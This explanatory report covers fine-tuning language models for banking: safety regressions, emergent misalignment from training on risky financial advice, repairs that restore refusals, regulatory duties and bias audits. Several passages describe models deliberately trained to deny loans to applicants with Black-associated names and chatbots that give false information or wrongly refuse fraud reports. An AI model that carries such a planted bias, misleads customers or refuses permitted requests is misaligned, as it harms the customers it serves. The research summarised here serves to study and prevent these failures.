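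Paramkusham corrected the program and rescored the saved replies. The corrected figures were 8.5% before legal training and 10.2% after it, a rise of less than two points instead of 57. Both versions of the paper were based on the same replies. A bank that finds a sudden loss of refusals should read some of the replies before concluding that the model has become unsafe.

### Reading safety scores alongside capability

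A model can also seem less safe because it has lost the ability to write a sensible reply. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues argued in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026) that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model learns its task, as a firm would, and only then measure safety. Otherwise they may report a loss of safety in a version nobody would use.

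They trained four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights on harmless tasks, including school mathematics, science questions and reading comprehension, then tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. Safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the training data, then improved in later ones. By the fifth pass, when accuracy on the task was usually highest, the 8B models were on average about as safe as before training.

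Some models even became safer. A 4B Qwen model gave harmful answers to 27.0% of the requests before training, compared with 8.5% for the version that scored best at mathematics.

The misleading results came from tasks with very short answers. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, its measured rate of harmful answers rose to 48.7%. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation and answered many harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, the model that judged the replies, labelled many of these letters unsafe, so the rise reflected the reply format rather than a loss of safety.

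A bank could run into the same problem with a headline classifier that answers only with labels. If the classifier replied "merger" to a request for help committing fraud, a keyword test like Paramkusham's would count the reply as compliance because it contains no refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring whether replies are coherent as well as safe.

Results also depend on the test. After mathematics training, an 8B Llama model seemed safer on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Counting refusals can also give different results from judging harm, because a model can answer a harmful request safely by explaining the risks without giving usable instructions.

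### When the training data contains bad advice

Training a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals, but training it on a narrow set of bad financial advice can also make it give harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this broader change emergent misalignment.

Turner and colleagues produced the effect in 2025 with several sets of bad advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that risky financial advice had the strongest effect in those experiments. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of 6,000 financial questions with answers that recommend, for example, putting emergency savings into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. Each answer is only subtly risky, and none contains an instruction to behave badly on other subjects.

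Training on risky financial data can misalign even a fairly big model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), this training raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after training on risky financial advice, as they did with bad medical advice or advice about extreme sports. One of them had behaved much better beforehand because of its initial training, but this gave it no real protection.

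A small LoRA update doesn't prevent the problem either. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), even rank-1 updates, the smallest that LoRA allows, can cause it.

Removing obviously bad advice from the training data may not be enough. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared training on obviously wrong answers with training on subtly wrong ones in eight fields, including personal finance. Both made models misaligned, and the subtle errors did so slightly more often. This matters to a bank that wants to train on transcripts of past conversations, because an unsuitable recommendation can sound professional.

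However, the training sets in these experiments contained only bad advice. The results don't show how a model would respond to a few poor recommendations among thousands of sound ones, which is closer to what a bank's records would contain. The measured rates are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that they change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points to several methods that can quickly restore a model's behaviour, so the damage need not be permanent.

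### Can a firm restore refusals?

When Paramkusham tried replay by mixing conversations from a publicly available safety dataset into the training data, Gemma and Llama complied with harmful requests more often, by 9.6 percentage points on average. Replay had seemed an obvious remedy because it was part of the method with which Riemer and colleagues almost eliminated forgetting.

The results also varied widely between seeds. Gemma, trained on clean financial data with replay, failed to refuse 2% of harmful requests in one run, 15% in another and 69.5% in the third.

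The likely cause is that most of the replayed conversations were helpful answers rather than refusals. Training Gemma on conversations from the same collection, without any financial data, raised the share of harmful requests it did not refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%. Comparing the financial runs with and without replay isn't entirely fair to replay, because the runs with replay used about 61,500 financial examples and the others only 15,000. Still, a bank that wants replay to preserve refusals should make sure the replayed examples include refusals.

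Paramkusham's other two remedies did little better. One trained the models to prefer safer replies, but its training error stayed at about 0.693, or ln 2, the value for a model that doesn't distinguish the preferred reply from the rejected one. The other added a separately trained safety update to the weights. This left refusals almost unchanged but lowered Gemma's truthfulness by a further 0.04.

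Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method that changes the LoRA update after training. It treats the difference in weights between a developer's safety-trained model and its pretrained version as a direction of safety. Where the LoRA update departs too far from that direction, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along it.

In the 8B Llama model trained on mathematics, the safest SafeLoRA version reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy on the task fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. Another setting gave 3.2% harmful answers and 67.8% accuracy, which most firms would prefer. In an 8B Qwen model trained on science questions, even the safest SafeLoRA version gave slightly more harmful answers than ordinary LoRA, and its accuracy was about ten points lower.

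In a November 2026 study from Ohio State University, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues tested a repair on publicly available finance-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They gave each model 100 general harmful requests and 142 financial ones, in plain words. The table shows the percentage that each model failed to refuse.

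| Finance-tuned model | General requests, before repair | General requests, after repair | Financial requests, before repair | Financial requests, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 0 | 71.8 | 7.0 |

Chhabra and colleagues don't give the refusal rates from before the financial training, so we can't tell from the table how much of Gemma's 71.8% was due to that training. A bank that tested Gemma only on general requests before the repair would have seen a 21% failure rate and might not have suspected how often the model would go along with financial ones.

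The repair needs no further training. It first compares the base model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a request, for harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a "refusal direction", r. The method then changes selected weight matrices in the adapted model:

W′ = W + α · r · rᵀ · W̃

Here W̃ is the part of W most active on harmful requests, and α sets the strength of the change. When a request activates that part, the new weights push the model's activations further along r, making refusal more likely. A harmless request should activate it much less, so the model's behaviour should stay nearly the same.

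The repair made the Gemma model worse in some respects. Its refusal rate on 1,000 harmless instructions rose by 1.3 percentage points. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 86% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and from 68.0% to 66.7% on a test of financial questions. In a test of long conversations, its score for remembering earlier instructions fell from 29.4% to 13.0%, although its scores on the other three parts of that test rose.

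The repair helped the finance version of Llama very little, as unrefused financial requests fell only from 12 to about 10. Chhabra and colleagues also had to choose the repair's strength and extent separately for each model, so a bank that retrains its model would probably have to tune the repair again and repeat the tests.

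## How does a lost ability become a compliance breach or a loss to a customer?

A model that has become worse at arithmetic causes harm only when someone relies on a wrong answer. The consequences depend on what the firm uses the model for and whether anyone spots the mistake in time. The firm's duties are usually the same whether an employee mistyped a repayment figure or a retrained model miscalculated it.

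### What a firm owes its customers

In June 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency responsible for consumer finance law, said in *Chatbots in consumer finance* that chatbots must comply with the same federal laws as the processes they replace, and that firms may be liable when their chatbots don't.

One of those laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to explain why it refused someone credit. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards. If a language model drafts the letter and gives existing debts as the reason, when the real reason was a short employment history, the letter breaches the rule even if the refusal was sound.

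The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 but left this duty in place. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* reports that the amendments cover three subjects: disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Disparate impact means that a practice which looks neutral harms one protected group more than others. The CFPB now holds that the Act doesn't cover unintentional effects of this kind, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

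A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 narrows disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender whose updated model unintentionally refuses more applicants of one race is less likely to face action from the agency. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule destroys the agency's fair-lending enforcement. But Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act. Mortgage lenders also have to follow the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that claims under that Act can be based on discriminatory effects.

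British duties are broader. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty* (2026) sets out the three general rules of the Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has applied since July 2023. Firms must act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. Researchers have written so much about forgetting that a firm might struggle to argue that harm from an untested update was unforeseeable. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026) adds that information should be fair, clear and not misleading, and reach customers when they need it. The Equality Act 2010 generally bans indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, unless the firm can justify the practice.

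Recommending an investment brings further duties. A British firm must ask about the customer's knowledge, finances and objectives, and recommend only suitable investments. American brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest. A bank may try to avoid these duties by instructing its assistant to explain products without recommending any, but that depends on the model following the instruction.

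According to Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025), the FCA said in December 2025 that its existing rules could manage the risks of AI advice. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned on AI in retail finance, left the Consumer Duty unchanged in July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

Firms had found it hard to work out how those rules apply, so in October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. The examples, in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), come from its supervisory work and from trials with firms. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists vulnerable customers as one focus and predicts closer supervision. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers have warned of enforcement over failings the FCA found at more than 200 firms. According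 to *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026), the FCA added a statement on AI agents in November, telling firms to communicate transparently.

### How each loss reaches a customer

The same regression can threaten several duties at once, and the table gives only the most direct connections.

| What the model gets worse at | What may happen to a customer | Duty at risk |
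|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The customer budgets for the wrong repayment | Information that isn't misleading |
| Following instructions | A disclosure is missing, or the assistant recommends a product | Required disclosures; suitable advice |
| Keeping to the source | A summary contains invented figures, or a refusal letter gives a false reason | Information that isn't misleading; accurate reasons for refusing credit |
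| Recognising harmless requests | The assistant refuses to help | Customer support; handling of disputes |
| Judging cases as before | Decisions shift against one group | Equal treatment |

Take a loan of £10,000 at 7% a year, repaid monthly over five years. With i = 0.07/12, the payment is

10,000 × i / (1 − (1 + i)⁻⁶⁰) = £198.01

A model that left out the interest and divided the loan by 60 would quote £166.67, leaving the customer about £31 short every month. A calculator removes the arithmetic error, but the model still has to use it and enter the right loan, rate and term.

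Refusals can do harm too. Under US rules on electronic payments, a customer may report an unauthorised transfer orally or in writing, and the bank then generally has ten business days to investigate. Suppose a customer types "there's fraud on my account" and an over-cautious assistant replies that it can't discuss fraud. The message could still count as a report, but nobody has started the investigation. Firms could cause this problem when they try to restore lost refusals, because the repair that Chhabra and colleagues used also made their Gemma model refuse slightly more harmless requests.

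Invented figures are most dangerous in documents that look finished. An investor who reads in a summary that a company earned USD 1.3 billion has no obvious reason to suspect the number and may buy shares because of it. An adviser who relies on the same summary may give unsuitable advice.

### A hypothetical update

Suppose a bank's assistant handles 50,000 conversations a month with customers in financial hardship, and the bank must tell each customer that free, independent debt advice is available. The assistant leaves this out of 0.5% of conversations, or 250 a month. The bank then trains the model further on documents about new products, and omissions rise to 1.5%, or 750 a month.

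The bank scores every conversation out of 100 and takes off 20 points for a missing disclosure. The extra omissions affect 1% of conversations, so they lower the average by only 0.2 points, say from 88.0 to 87.8. If the same training made other answers clearer and added half a point, the average would rise to 88.3, and the update would look like an improvement.

Over a year, 6,000 more customers would miss the disclosure. Many would lose nothing, because they already knew about debt advice or wouldn't have sought it. Others might go on paying charges that an adviser could have helped them avoid. The bank would have broken the disclosure rule in all 6,000 cases, whether or not the customer lost money.

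The FCA expects firms to look for harm of this kind. In a July review, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026), the FCA describes checking whether customers get good outcomes in practice as a key part of the Consumer Duty. Smaller firms may use a short list of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm. In the example, the bank would need to count missing disclosures separately.

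### What chatbots have got wrong

Customers of American banks have complained to the CFPB about chatbots that wasted their time, gave them inaccurate information or kept them from reaching a person. According to the CFPB, wrong information could lead a customer to choose an unsuitable product or incur fees for a mishandled payment. *New CFPB report highlights concerns with growing use of chatbots* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2023) notes that a chatbot may also fail to recognise when a customer is invoking a legal right, and that failures may affect people with limited English more.

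The CFPB said in a post that it was monitoring banks' chatbots and would use all its tools to prevent harm, but it has since archived the post. The complaints are also weak evidence about training, because many bank chatbots in 2023 followed scripts or matched keywords instead of using a large language model.

In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that he could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its site. The decision doesn't bind financial regulators, but a bank would be in a similar position if its chatbot contradicted the correct terms on its website.

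In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions on money and other consumer matters to six general AI tools, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*. In one question, Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings or investment account. The actual allowance was £20,000. Which? found that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules.

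In 2026 Which? tested the free versions of five AI tools on 15 money questions. Researchers marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy, and average marks ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Google's Gemini. Because answers could earn partial marks, 67% doesn't mean that a third of them were wrong. ChatGPT invented a savings product, and Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

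Google fairly objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with web search turned on. Retrieval from a bank's current documents should prevent many of the outdated answers. It would help less with the ISA question, where the model has to notice the customer's mistake.

None of these complaints, rulings or tests shows that domain adaptation caused a customer's loss. The Which? tests used general products that no bank had trained further, and the CFPB didn't compare a model before and after training. Firms also have little reason to publish which update preceded a complaint, so outsiders might never hear of such a case. The claim that financial training harms customers is an inference from the regressions measured in laboratories and the duties that clearly apply to the resulting errors.

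### Language models in lending and complaints

Lenders don't normally use a language model alone to assess credit risk. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) notes that these models usually do worse than established methods on tables of figures, but that lenders may combine the two. Many experiments test language models on credit decisions, though most use models with no financial training.

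Tripathy and Buckmann, Bank of England staff writing in a personal capacity, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with names typical of White Americans and 27.13% of those with names typical of Black Americans. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 favouring the first group and 10 the second.

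They then deliberately trained the model to reject applicants with Black-associated names. A rank-1 LoRA update to one layer, with 5,888 trainable weights and 500 pairs of examples, was enough to produce a consistent bias against new applicants with such names. A fairness result for a base model may therefore not hold after even a tiny change to the weights. Ordinary financial training doesn't aim to create this bias, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a bank would cause it by accident.

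*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found racial gaps without such training. With brief prompts, three of five open models showed a gap in mortgage interest rates of at least 0.131 percentage points, the gap an earlier study found in actual lending. More detailed prompts, which also stated the applicant's race, generally reduced the gaps. The results may differ from Tripathy and Buckmann's because the models and prompts differed, and because a stated race is a more direct cue than a name.

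Bias can also affect who hears about a loan. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026), GPT-4o rated an advertisement for personal loans "good" for men in all ten runs and "fair" for women in all ten, although only the gender in the search query changed. This was one of only two loan advertisements tested.

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions that loan officers ask about bank statements and application forms. The researchers, from Columbia University and the mortgage software firm Tidalwave, built 188 cases from 47 real questions. They scored lists of transactions with F1, which rewards finding the right items and penalises adding wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, at 80.8%. Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 24B, smaller models of the kind a bank might host, scored 51.2% and 38.5%.

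When Toles and colleagues asked which deposits could be of foreign origin, the models flagged 15.7% of deposits from senders with English names and 74.0% of deposits from senders with other names. The word "could" invites suspicion, and some names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, which an American bank statement would rarely contain. But after the researchers rewrote those names in Latin letters, the models still flagged 52.9%. A lender that asked for extra documents whenever a model flagged a deposit would burden some applicants because of a sender's name. The CFPB's new rule might not protect the lender, since reacting to a name is arguably different treatment rather than the side effect of a neutral rule.

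### Different decisions for the same complaint

An update can also make decisions less fair to individuals without affecting any group much. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows how large this kind of unfairness can be even without an update. Priest took complaints from the CFPB's public database and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles, varying the writer's apparent age, education, wealth and location but keeping the facts. Three systems then decided whether the customer should get money, another remedy or nothing.

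In the final test on 1,000 complaints, the rates at which different groups got money differed by no more than half a percentage point. But GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. Jev, the commercial classifier that repeated its verdicts reliably in Khatchadourian's test, did so 2.6% to 3.3% of the time. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6% of cases. If it had awarded money at random at that rate, its decisions on two versions would have differed about 16% of the time (2 × 0.086 × 0.914), so the facts mattered far more than the wording.

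Some of the rewrites changed a fact. Two other models checked a sample, and one flagged important changes in 3.3% of the rewrites, the other in 11.7%. Among the rewrites that passed this check, GPT-4o-mini's decisions still differed 94% as often as they did across all versions of the same complaints.

Simple remedies only partly worked. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social-class gap by 87%. But it didn't make individual decisions clearly more stable, and it reversed two of Jev's gaps. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for people in India, found that telling models to be fair reduced bias in many of them, but that the effect depended heavily on the model.

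### What human review catches and misses

If a person checks an answer before the customer sees it, an error may cause no harm. Such checks work best when the reviewer can compare the answer with something definite. A loan officer can check a repayment figure with a calculator, or look up each transaction a model has listed.

Omissions from a list of transactions are harder to find than wrong inclusions, because a reviewer has to read the whole bank statement to notice them. On *MortarBench* questions that asked for such a list, Gemini included at least one wrong item in 36.7% of cases but never left out a right one. An officer who read the list could catch all of those errors. Toles and colleagues then had the models rate their confidence in each item and dropped every item below the top rating. Gemini's wrong inclusions fell to 29.3% of questions, while its omissions rose from zero to 3.3%.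 GPT-5.5's omissions rose from 1.3% to 7.7%. The filter improved both models' overall scores, but it replaced some errors that a reviewer could see on the list with omissions.

Asking the model again may not expose a mistake. When Gemini got one version of a question wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get a second version wrong as when it had got the first one right. Toles and colleagues conclude that most errors come from false beliefs and few from chance. The ratio alone doesn't prove this, because some questions are harder than others. A model that guessed at random, with even odds, on the hardest fifth of questions and got the rest right would have a ratio of nine. Toles and colleagues also conclude that people still need to oversee these systems, but they didn't test how many errors loan officers would catch.

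The number of conversations also limits what staff can review. If reading one of the hypothetical bank's hardship conversations takes three minutes, reading all 50,000 takes 2,500 hours a month, or the full-time work of about sixteen people. If staff instead read a random 200 each month, they would find an average of one missing disclosure a month before the update and three after it. In about one month in five after the update, they would find one or none, and could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

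Ordinary software could search every conversation for the disclosure or add it automatically, but something has to recognise that the customer is in hardship. A customer may write only that "things have been a bit tight since March". If the model misses this, the software won't add the disclosure and the conversation won't reach the staff who review hardship cases. Customers whom the assistant wrongly refuses to help may also give up without complaining, so a bank that reviews only complaints and completed cases would miss them.

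## Can a firm choose how much general ability to give up for financial skill?

If adapting a model to finance has made it worse at following instructions, a bank can train again with gentler settings or undo part of the training. Either approach might give the bank a controllable trade-off, meaning a setting with known effects that lets it choose how much general ability to give up for financial skill. Researchers at Capital One proposed such a setting in November 2025 and tested it on the company's own documents. It kept more general ability than the alternatives they tried, but their headline claim combines figures from different settings, and other methods offer comparable control.

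### Why undoing part of the training can work

In a simplified example, a model has a single weight, w. Its error on general questions is w², and its error on financial questions is (1 − w)². The base model has w = 0, so its general error is 0 and its financial error is 1. Financial training moves w to 1, which raises the general error to 1 and lowers the financial error to 0.

Halfway between, at w = 0.5, each error is 0.25, a quarter of its maximum. Small steps back from full training give an even better trade-off. Each curve is almost flat near its own lowest point, so moving w from 1 to 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the financial error and takes 0.19 off the general error.

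Model merging, which means combining the weights of two related models into one without training again, applies this idea to billions of weights. If Φ₀ stands for the base model's weights and Φ₁ for the adapted model's, the simplest blend is

Φ = Φ₀ + λ(Φ₁ − Φ₀)

where λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the adapted one.

Real networks may not behave like the one-weight model, because they multiply weights together. Suppose a model computes a × b and the right answer is 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both correct, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives 0. An adapted model is usually much closer to its base than these pairs are to each other, though long training can move it a long way. The error curves can also be lopsided. If the general error jumped to its maximum as soon as w passed 0.3, moving back to 0.5 would recover nothing. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge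 in model merging-based continual learning* (2025), a study of image models, links the success of blending to "mode connectivity", roughly whether a path of low error connects the two models.

### How SPEAR-MM decides what to undo

Capital One's method, SPEAR-MM, starts with two finished models: Llama 3.1 8B and the version that the bank trained on its internal documents. It compares them one weight matrix at a time and gives each matrix two scores. One measures how much the matrix changed:

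SWCI = SNR × ‖W₁ − W₀‖ / (‖W₀‖ + ε)

W₀ is the matrix in the base model, and W₁ is the same matrix after training. The bars denote a matrix's size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio, which estimates how far the matrix's structure stands out from random variation. If the original matrix has size 100, the change from training has size 5, and the SNR is 2, the score is 0.1.

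The other score uses singular values, written σ, which measure how strongly a matrix amplifies its input along its main directions:

SVDR = Σᵢ [σᵢ(W₀) − σᵢ(W₁)] / (Σᵢ σᵢ(W₀) + ε)

The sums include the k largest singular values. If these add up to 50 before training and 48 after, the score is 0.04. The score can be zero even after a large change, as it would be if training rotated a matrix's main directions without changing its singular values.

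The program puts both scores on a common scale and adds them in chosen proportions. It then ranks attention matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens matter, separately from MLP matrices, which process each token independently. In each group, it moves the highest-ranked matrices back towards their base values.

It does this by spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two matrices instead of a straight line:

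W = [sin((1 − t)θ) · W₁ + sin(tθ) · W₀] / sin θ

The angle between the matrices is θ, and t runs from 0 (keep the adapted matrix) to 1 (restore the base one). Blending along an arc keeps the result from shrinking. But for two matrices of equal size 12 degrees apart, a straight-line midpoint would be only about half a percent smaller than either matrix, so the arc matters little unless training has rotated a matrix by a large angle.

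Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested three settings. Conservative restores 40% of the MLP matrices and 40% of the attention matrices, Balanced restores 50% and 60%, and Aggressive restores 60% and 95%. The names refer to how much training the method undoes, so Aggressive protects general ability most.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues write that a high SWCI probably marks financial knowledge, so it is puzzling that their method undoes the highest-ranked changes. This may work because the same large changes also do the most damage, but the team didn't try restoring the lowest-ranked matrices for comparison. In the Aggressive setting, the ranking hardly matters for attention, since it decides only which 5% of the matrices to leave alone. They also don't give the values of t or the proportions used to combine the scores, so another bank couldn't reproduce the blends exactly.

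### What Capital One measured

The table shows percentage retention on three of the seven general tests and on average. The last column gives the improvement on CloseQA, a private test of about 1,000 factual questions.

| Method | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-HARD | Average of seven | CloseQA gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full continual pretraining | 69.5 | 53.1 | 33.8 | 69.7 | +64.9 |
| Continual pretraining with LoRA | 90.9 | 84.4 | 55.3 | 85.6 | not given |
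| Eight layers frozen in training | 89.5 | 85.7 | 55.3 | 86.1 | not given |
| SPEAR-MM, Conservative | 89.6 | 88.3 | 55.3 | 86.8 | +54.6 |
| SPEAR-MM, Balanced | 94.9 | 90.3 | 55.9 | 88.7 | +53.3 |
| SPEAR-MM, Aggressive | 97.5 | 92.2 | 67.0 | 91.2 | +51.9 |

All three settings kept far more general ability than full continual pretraining. The advantage over simpler methods was smaller. The Conservative setting retained 1.2 points more than LoRA and 0.7 points more than freezing eight layers. The Aggressive setting retained 5.6 points more than LoRA, but without LoRA's financial scores, a reader can't tell whether it offered a better trade-off between general ability and financial skill.

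Full continual pretraining didn't even improve all the financial work. When models wrote summaries without seeing an example first, it lowered the score by 90.3, whereas the Conservative blend raised it by 40.1. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues call these percentage points, but the score can't exceed 100, so a base model that scored high enough to lose 90.3 points could not also gain 40.1. The figures are presumably percentage changes, and the CloseQA figures may be too.

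Averaged over the four financial measures, the change was −13.5 for full pretraining, +27.5 for Conservative, +26.0 for Balanced and +24.6 for Aggressive. Full pretraining had damaged skills that summaries depend on, so undoing part of it improved both the model's financial work and its general ability. The trade-off appears only among the three settings, where gaining 4.4 points of general retention lowers this average by about three points.

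### Where the headline goes beyond the tables

The abstract reports 91.2% retention of general ability "while maintaining 94% of domain adaptation gains", but no single setting achieved both by the same measure. The Aggressive setting retained 91.2% of general ability and kept 80% of full pretraining's gain on CloseQA (51.9 / 64.9). The 94% matches the Conservative setting, which retained 86.8% of general ability, but only relative to the smaller gain from supervised fine-tuning (54.6 / 57.8). Conservative kept 84% of the gain from full pretraining.

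Fine-tuning might be the right comparison if the blends started from the fine-tuned model, but Kapusuzoglu and colleagues don't make the starting point clear. They also switch between the two comparisons, so they credit Balanced with 92% of the gain in one paragraph and 82% in the next.

The claimed savings in computing also vary. They are 90% in the abstract, 60% in the conclusion and over 99% in the efficiency section. Training took about 18,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), and each blend took another 1.5 GPU-hours. The 99% figure leaves out the original training run. Counting that run, SPEAR-MM saves about 80% if a bank would otherwise have trained five versions from scratch, and about 90% if it would have trained ten.

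The study uses only one model, which has eight billion weights, and private data that nobody outside the bank can check. It doesn't report how much results would vary across repeated runs. It includes no safety tests, so it doesn't show whether any of the blends refuses harmful requests or invents figures.

### Mixing in general text

A firm can also set the trade-off during training by choosing how much general text to include. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, give a formula for the result. If L₀ is the model's error in predicting general text before training, the error afterwards is

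L = L₀ + A · Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp) · N)ᵅ + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens of new text and p the share of general text in the mix. The researchers, from Apple, estimated the other constants separately for each of twelve kinds of text.

One kind was emails from Enron, the failed energy company, for which α is 0.46 and B is 1,560. Making 1% of the mix general text divides the middle term by (1 + 15.6)^0.46, or about 3.6. For their largest model and three million tokens of email, this reduces the predicted rise in error from about 0.11 to 0.07. Most of the remaining 0.07 is E, which they attribute to restarting training with larger steps than it had used at the end.

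The formula's predictions were off by 0.49% on average, and by 0.83% when Bethune and colleagues fitted it on smaller models and applied it to larger ones. These are percentages of the model's total error, so if that total is 3, 0.49% is about 0.015, or about a fifth of a rise of 0.07. The models had at most 1.3 billion weights, and they were tested on text prediction, which can miss a decline in how well a model follows instructions.

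The finding that 1% is enough comes from training on at most 30 million tokens. *EvoLM*, which trained on 50 billion, got its best results with a much larger share of general data. *Finetune Once* (2025) notes that the right ratio tends to depend on the field and that finding it takes repeated trials. Trying every whole-number ratio from one to five parts of general data per part of financial data would mean processing 20 times as much data as the financial dataset contains.

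The quality of the general text also matters. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news information, adapted two open Qwen models. In trials on smaller models, replacing publicly available general text with a carefully selected mix raised average scores on three coding tests by 5.4 points. A bank that records only the percentage of general text would therefore leave out the quality of that text, which can also affect the model's scores.

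### Changing the step size

A firm can try smaller training steps at no extra cost, and they can preserve much more of a model's general ability. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose software tools. The version trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 9.27 points higher on general abilities than the version that scored highest on the tool test. Its tool score was 1.03 points lower, a difference of one question out of 97.

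They suggest a rule that would suit a bank. The firm sets a forgetting budget of, say, one point, rejects every version of the model that loses more than that on average across nine general abilities, and picks the remaining version that does best at the new task. Those abilities include refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to get around refusals. A model could lose nine points on refusing harmful requests and none on the other eight abilities, and still pass. A bank would therefore need separate limits for the abilities it must keep.

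Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, the kind of training that Fin-SD uses. It worked better under poor settings, but the model could still lose a lot of general ability when they judged versions only by their performance on the new task.

Lowering the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, doesn't always protect a model's general ability. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass on worked reasoning. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 64.2% to 54.3% with a learning rate of 0.00005, and to 40.5% with a rate of 0.00001. The model trained at the lower rate also learned less of the new task, so a bank that chose that rate out of caution would have had a worse model in both respects. The model may have been stuck partway through learning a new style of answer, though a second pass left its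 IFEval score almost unchanged at 41.6%.

### Penalising changes and limiting LoRA's rank

A training program can also penalise changes to weights that matter for general ability. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, call their version LaLoRA. It minimises

(error on the new task) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ hᵢ dᵢ²

where dᵢ is how far LoRA weight i has moved from its starting value. The number hᵢ estimates how sharply the general error curves in that direction. Training can then move weights freely where the curve is flat and is held back where it is steep. A plain penalty treats all the weights alike.

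They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics and measured its general accuracy on three commonsense tests. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Method | General accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, set for retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, set for learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Plain penalty, set for retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
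| Plain penalty, set for learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |

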